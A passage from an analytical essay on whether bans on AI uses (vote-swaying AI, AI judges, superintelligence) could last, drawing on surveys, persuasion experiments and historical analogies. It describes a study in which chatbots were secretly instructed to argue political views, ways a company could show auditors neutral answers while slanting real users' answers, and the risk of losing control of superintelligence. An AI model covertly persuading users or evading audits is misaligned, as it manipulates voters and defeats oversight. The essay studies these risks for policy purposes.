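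No single measure of fairness suits every sphere either. Equal opportunity may be enough when people compete for jobs, but it isn't enough for voting. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) gives the example of a test that people must pass before voting. Everyone might have an equal opportunity to take it, but those who failed would be denied a vote that all citizens should have.

The spheres argument therefore applies to optimization better than the other arguments, because it doesn't depend on a sale or an injured seller. It supports separate rules for each area about which facts and targets a system may use. It would support a complete ban only where no target is acceptable. Choosing other people's votes for them is a plausible example, since even a system that chose accurately would take over a decision that belongs to the voter.

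### What Americans would keep from machines

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked Americans which jobs they would hand over to AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults each rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was, then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

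The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with existing AI and 58 percent with better and cheaper AI. People considered another 12 percent off-limits however well the machines performed. That presumably leaves about 30 percent that people wouldn't automate but don't consider off-limits.

Friis and Riley also measured repugnance from 1 to 7, meaning how far people thought that using AI in a job was inherently wrong whatever its benefits. Roth posted the highest and lowest scores in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026):

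| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The survey collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so the order within each group of five could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the groups is far too large for that. The first group includes care, childhood and justice. The second includes search marketing, which is largely optimizing for clicks and sales, although Zuboff wants to outlaw much of the online advertising business.

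Repugnance also protects some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White people and women. They warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality, though it partly reduces inequality between men and women.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 specific uses. People rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and whether it had qualities such as being risky or unnatural. These are some of the average ratings, with the qualities on a scale from 0 to 1:

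| Use of AI | Acceptable (1–7) | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A robot caring for children | 1.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Deciding whom to vote for | 2.11 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| A robot caring for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
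| Choosing everything a person reads and watches | 4.86 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The differences roughly match the philosophers' arguments. Unnaturalness stands out for childcare, where the corruption argument is most convincing. Reduced accountability stands out for voting and sentencing, where the decision affects other people. But all three also seemed risky, and that objection could fade as the technology improves.

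Five qualities, the three in the table plus benefit and dishonesty, together predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable people found the uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent, so people were weighing more than those two. The 91.4 percent probably overstates how well the qualities explain people's judgments, since the same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability of each use, and may have called a use risky because they disliked it. In a stricter test that averaged the views of a use's supporters and opponents, the figure fell to 46.6 percent.

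The public's objections and the moral arguments support different kinds of ban. Most of the arguments support limits on optimizing for particular targets, such as minutes of a child's attention. The surveys asked about jobs and uses, and people objected to some of these regardless of the target. They were fairly relaxed about AI choosing their media, though companies' targets there have drawn much criticism, perhaps because the question didn't mention that a company might be maximizing their viewing time.

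### What a firm no is worth

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, found that most participants did not oppose AI. Most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier abstract of the paper reports this pattern for art, companionship and legal work, three of the four uses studied.

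This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that better performance wins people over, because they reported on the public as a whole and the preprint's result concerns a minority who already objected.

The researchers also analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to a co-author's summary, which Marginal Revolution reposted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, headlines treated AI as a moral issue even more than they did vaccines or genetically modified food. This moral framing rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines are weak evidence of what readers believe, and they may differ between countries. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a cautionary bias in the North American ones.

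The evidence doesn't establish the conclusion in the co-author's summary that opponents who keep changing their reasons are feeling rather than thinking. An abolitionist would also have said that no benefit could change his view of slavery, and he would have had a good reason. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a categorical objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

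These convictions seem to affect behavior. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less, and the researchers had measured some of their views up to 573 days earlier. But people who expect little from AI might both condemn and avoid it, so the figure doesn't prove that conviction caused the difference.

A firm answer in a survey also doesn't show that the conviction will last. Attitudes to life insurance and sports betting changed, and two in five of the people in Tetlock's research who firmly opposed organ markets relented when he described the proposal differently. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a given purpose tended to find that use more acceptable. This must be partly because people try what they already approve of, but familiarity may also change their minds.

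AI care could gain acceptance as life insurance did, which became respectable once husbands saw it as a duty to their families. A son who lives abroad may come to feel that he owes his mother a care robot. Opposition to AI judges may last longer, because people who lose in court will always have a reason to attack how the court decided.

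## Whether bans on AI optimization would meet the conditions for survival

Firm public opposition to AI judges would meet only one of the seven conditions that seem to help a ban last. The table below scores three possible rules on all seven. The first would forbid tuning an AI system to change how people vote, the second would keep AI from deciding child custody or criminal sentences, and the third would forbid developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. None of these rules concerns a sale, so the column on lawful supply shows whether people could get the same thing without the banned AI. The scores are judgments, as they were for the older bans.

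| AI that the rule forbids | Easy to recognize | Nobody can enforce the deal | Lawful without the banned AI | Other outlet | Organized defenders | Agreement abroad | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tuned to sway votes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI deciding custody or sentences | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

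### AI tuned to sway votes

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but it classes AI meant to influence voting as high-risk, which brings extra duties instead of a ban. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of American bills, showed only one that had become law by August, and it deals with intimate images published without consent.

Campaigns have good reason to want persuasive AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points toward their side on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat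 about a neutral topic. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore want to hold its AI conversations with voters shortly before election day.

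In those experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. One openly persuasive conversation moved a different group by 21 points.

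The chatbot secretly instructed to persuade participants seldom had a chance to do so. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. Participants who had more conversations in which it brought up basic income were no more persuaded. Elections would probably offer even fewer chances. Anthropic's figures, cited by Velez and colleagues, show that only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, although the midterms were weeks away. But the study's chatbot was only instructed to persuade. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, which might work better.

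Campaigns would therefore probably lose little from a ban on hidden persuasion, which doesn't seem to work very well. They would lose more from a ban on all AI tuned to win votes, because it outperforms professional canvassers, and they could fairly object to that ban if voters knew whose chatbot they were using.

A breach would also be hard to recognize. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuader's success correlated closely with the number of checkable claims it made, whether or not they were true. A company that trains a chatbot to give full answers may therefore make it a good persuader without intending to influence votes. A campaign could also have AI write messages for human volunteers to send, which would be a close substitute for the banned system.

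The campaign also doesn't depend on a bargain that courts could refuse to enforce. A vote buyer needs to know how each person he paid voted, but a campaign only needs to know whether its chatbot works on average, which it can learn by surveying people who talked to the chatbot and similar people who didn't. Parties that suspect their rivals of cheating would defend the ban, though they might also want to cheat. A foreign government would struggle to pay thousands of voters in person, but it could run a chatbot for them from abroad.

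### AI that decides custody or sentences

Some laws already keep machines from making courts' decisions. Since 1978, France has barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behavior on automated processing that evaluates the person's personality. Virginia passed a law in 2025 requiring a human decision-maker in sentencing, parole and other criminal justice decisions. China's highest court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but may not decide cases. These rules are less strict than a total ban on AI in court, but they show that countries with very different governments agree that machines should not make courts' decisions.

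Britain may go further. In the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted people to know when AI is used in decisions about them and to have a remedy when something goes wrong. Telling people would help a defendant discover a breach, but the committee asked for safeguards, not a ban on AI judges.

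Of the three rules, this one comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Human judges would still decide cases, so the ban would not deprive anyone of a judgment. Judges and lawyers are organized and have jobs to protect. Foreign law matters little, because a Virginia court can't send its defendants to an AI judge elsewhere. Every sentence also gives someone a reason to check whether the rule was broken, and an appeals court could throw out a sentence that a machine had decided. The state would gain nothing from breaking the rule if it then had to sentence the defendant again.

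The greater danger is that judges will keep the formal power to decide cases but let a program decide them. Suppose a judge follows a program's recommendation in 98 of 100 cases. She may have studied each case and agreed, or she may have signed the recommendations without checking them. An inspector couldn't tell which from the figure alone. A court could test its judges by giving them old cases with altered recommendations and seeing whether they notice. Without some such check, the ban could remain law while overworked judges stopped obeying it.

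Custody cases offer another way around the rule, because separating parents often settle out of court and could ask a chatbot to divide the child's week. A judge who approved their agreement would be the lawful decision-maker, even though neither she nor the parents had worked out the terms. This workaround might reduce pressure on the ban, but it would not preserve a person's attention to the child, which is part of what the ban was meant to protect.

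### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

The definition may cover more than the sponsors intend. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The strongest models of 2026 arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. Yet Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*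 (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. An inspector would have to test for these abilities, and the developer might not learn that it had broken the law until after it had trained the system.

A limit on computation would be easier to check. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) proposed fixed limits on how much total computation developers may use to train a model and how fast they may run it. He estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Inspectors could estimate this total from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

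But computation is only a proxy for ability. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After four years, a training run at the limit would achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computation at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and the companies could fight each reduction.

The bill was unlikely from the start to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a similar ban proposed by Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan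 (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The ban has organized supporters, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind whom Cappelletti quotes endorsing the American bill. But even groups that worry about superintelligence disagree about how to stop it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors but said he wanted a "more measured approach."

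Many supporters would also drop the ban under the right conditions. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne says he joined more than 800 prominent people in calling for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents. Aguirre thinks humanity could build such systems later if it judged them safe enough. These positions are reasonable, but they are conditional, unlike the belief that selling a child should never be allowed. Companies could therefore weaken support for the ban by persuading people that the safety problem was solved, even if it wasn't.

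### How these rules differ from a ban on a sale

A payment is a distinct event. Someone who gives a voter $5 has bribed him as surely as someone who gives him $500, and both people know it happened. Optimization is a matter of degree, and it takes place inside a system. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to maximize

user satisfaction + w × votes gained

where w is the weight that the developer puts on votes. The developer obeys the ban if w is 0 and plainly breaks it if w is 1. If w is 0.02, the chatbot may slant only one answer in several hundred, and a user who gets that answer has no way to tell. Even with w at 0, the chatbot might learn to praise one party because its users enjoy hearing it.

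The small number of leading AI developers makes inspection easier. Anyone with a healthy kidney or a ballot could sell it, but only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so regulators could post inspectors at all of them. But these companies are rich and well organized, like the opponents of several bans that ended. Their number will also stay small only while training remains expensive. Velez and colleagues built their secret persuader by writing instructions for two existing models rather than training one, and a small campaign could do the same.

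A ban on selling something usually still lets people give it away, but under the proposed ban nobody could lawfully receive a superintelligence even as a gift. Supporters of the ban reply that people don't need one. Aguirre thinks less powerful AI can supply nearly all the benefits people really want. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people could keep today's chatbots and that governments could make exceptions for medical AI. If so, people would have a good legal alternative. But someone with a disease that only a far more capable system could cure would still lose the chance of a cure.

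The most important difference is how much harm a single breach abroad could do. When another country allowed kidney sales, American patients could still get kidneys from donors at home. Britain could keep its own ban on the slave trade while it spent decades persuading other governments to join. Browne similarly wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home now and then build a coalition. But if he is right that an uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, one country that refused to join could make everyone else's restraint useless.

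### What could make a breach worthless

The secret ballot worked against vote buying because buyers couldn't check how people had voted. It also keeps AI developers from training a system directly on individual votes. They can still train it on people's stated voting intentions, which are a poorer proxy, so secrecy makes the optimization less accurate but doesn't prevent it. Three other measures might make breaking a ban less rewarding.

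One is a speed limit on AI replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practiced against it. This is the best experimental evidence that a rule could remove AI's advantage without anyone having to prove what its developer intended.

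A slow AI would still be as persuasive as a well-coached debating champion, though, and a campaign could run a million copies at once. The limit would remove AI's advantage within each conversation but not in numbers. The limit would also annoy people who wanted long answers on other subjects, so it would have to apply only to political conversations, and someone would have to decide which ones those were.

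Outside audits could also work against hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that whatever a chatbot secretly argues has to appear in its replies. Auditors could send the same questions every week and check whether the answers change. If they showed that a company was slanting its chatbot's answers, customers might leave, and the company would lose money and the audience it wanted to influence.

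The experiment offers only modest support for that hope. People whose chatbot argued with them rated it as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but their use of it did not clearly drop. An owner who wanted to decide one election might accept the loss of customers anyway. A company could also save its slanted answers for long-standing users and give neutral ones to auditors' new accounts, so audits would need access to the system itself or to conversations that real users had agreed to share.

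To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments could require chips with remote shutdown switches and emergency procedures for large data centers. A developer that broke the ban would then be unable to run its system. Like the secret ballot, this would reduce what someone gains by breaking the ban. But *Can a technology really be stopped?* concedes that switches would not solve the problem alone, since there may be no warning before a disaster, and governments may respond badly to a warning if they get one. The switches would also have to be in place before anyone broke the ban, and a government that was secretly building superintelligence could remove them from its own chips.

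None of these measures would do as much as the secret ballot did. They would work best alongside rules that made breaches easier to find, such as requirements to register large training runs and protections for employees who report breaches. An employee who knows the true value of w could provide better evidence than any number of test questions.

### What earlier technologies suggest

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often governments have given up powerful technologies. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust." The United States also never built a proposed bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. People remember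 failures of restraint more easily because arms races attract more attention than weapons that nobody built.

Many of these cases are weak precedents for a ban. Governments dropped some projects because they cost too much or looked unlikely to work. Officials' conflicts of interest ended the French hovertrain project. Inventors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to establish why a project ended, but he finds that treaties, public pressure or worries about danger did decide a few cases.

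Maas also thinks AI lacks several features that made past technologies easier to abandon. Countries more readily gave up technologies that would take many years to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, especially if a single institution controlled the work. AI companies can sell each improved model as soon as they finish it. He also listed public aversion as weak or missing. Public aversion has grown somewhat since 2022, as the surveys of Americans' objections to AI show, but the commercial rewards have grown too.

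*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Inspectors could monitor fissionable material, weapons tests and missiles, all of which are harder to hide than knowledge.

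Regulators did much worse with encryption. For about two decades, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales. Developers also wrote deliberately weak encryption into technical standards so that they could export it. Researchers found a related weakness in emergency services' radios as late as 2023.

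Restraint in genetic engineering succeeded in one case and failed in another. In the early 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers everywhere observed the pause, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on rules for resuming the work. But a Chinese scientist later edited the genes of human embryos despite his country's regulations and public warnings from other scientists, and in 2018 he announced that babies had been born from them. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to Vermeer, the outcomes differed partly because the scientists at Asilomar discussed a narrow set of safety risks, while gene editing raised ethical questions on which far more people disagreed.

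A ban on AI that sways votes looks most like the controls on encryption, because the product is software and anyone with a capable model can break the ban. A ban on superintelligence looks more like nuclear controls for as long as building it requires huge data centers and specialized chips. If developers could eventually build it on ordinary computers, that ban would look like the encryption controls too. A ban on AI judges fits none of the four comparisons well, because the government mainly has to control its own courts.

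Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. He notes that when campaigners called for one in 2023, many of those who signed the call ignored it. That pause was voluntary, though, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do if their executives faced prison.

### If a rival keeps building

Opponents of a superintelligence ban argue that it would only give China the lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," as Roll Call reported. Browne replies that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. Both could be right, depending on what each government expects the others to do.

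Suppose two governments are deciding whether to build a superintelligence. If only one builds it and keeps control, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. But in either case there is a 20 percent chance that the builders lose control, which costs each country 100. One government's average results would be these:

| Its choice | If the rival abstains | If the rival builds |
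|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −28 |
| Build | −12 | −20 |

In this example, a government does best to abstain if it trusts its rival to abstain, but to build if it expects its rival to build, even though both would be better off if neither did. They therefore need a way to reassure each other more than a way to punish cheating. But if they put the chance of losing control below about 9 percent, each would gain by cheating on a rival that kept its word. If a second builder raised that chance above 28 percent, a government should abstain even when its rival was building.

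The American bill addresses this problem by making a worldwide ban official policy, supported by export controls. But it would stop American developers before other countries agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause on those grounds. That same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions. Data center inspections would be one, since they could give each government a reason to believe the other had stopped.

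Even an enforceable ban could be too expensive to last. Suppose further AI progress would raise economic growth from 2 to 3 percent a year. After ten years of a ban that stopped this progress, national income would be about 9 percent lower than without the ban. By comparison, Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 2 percent of national income a year. An AI ban would also delay or prevent medical discoveries. Supporters answer that no amount of growth is worth a serious risk of extinction, so the two sides mostly disagree about how large that risk is.

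For a ban to last, the public would have to keep believing in the risk. Vermeer points out that Hiroshima, Nagasaki, later weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident gave people a lasting fear of nuclear technology. He doubts that AI will ever inspire the same fear. If a ban prevented a disaster, voters would also never see the evidence most likely to keep them supporting it.
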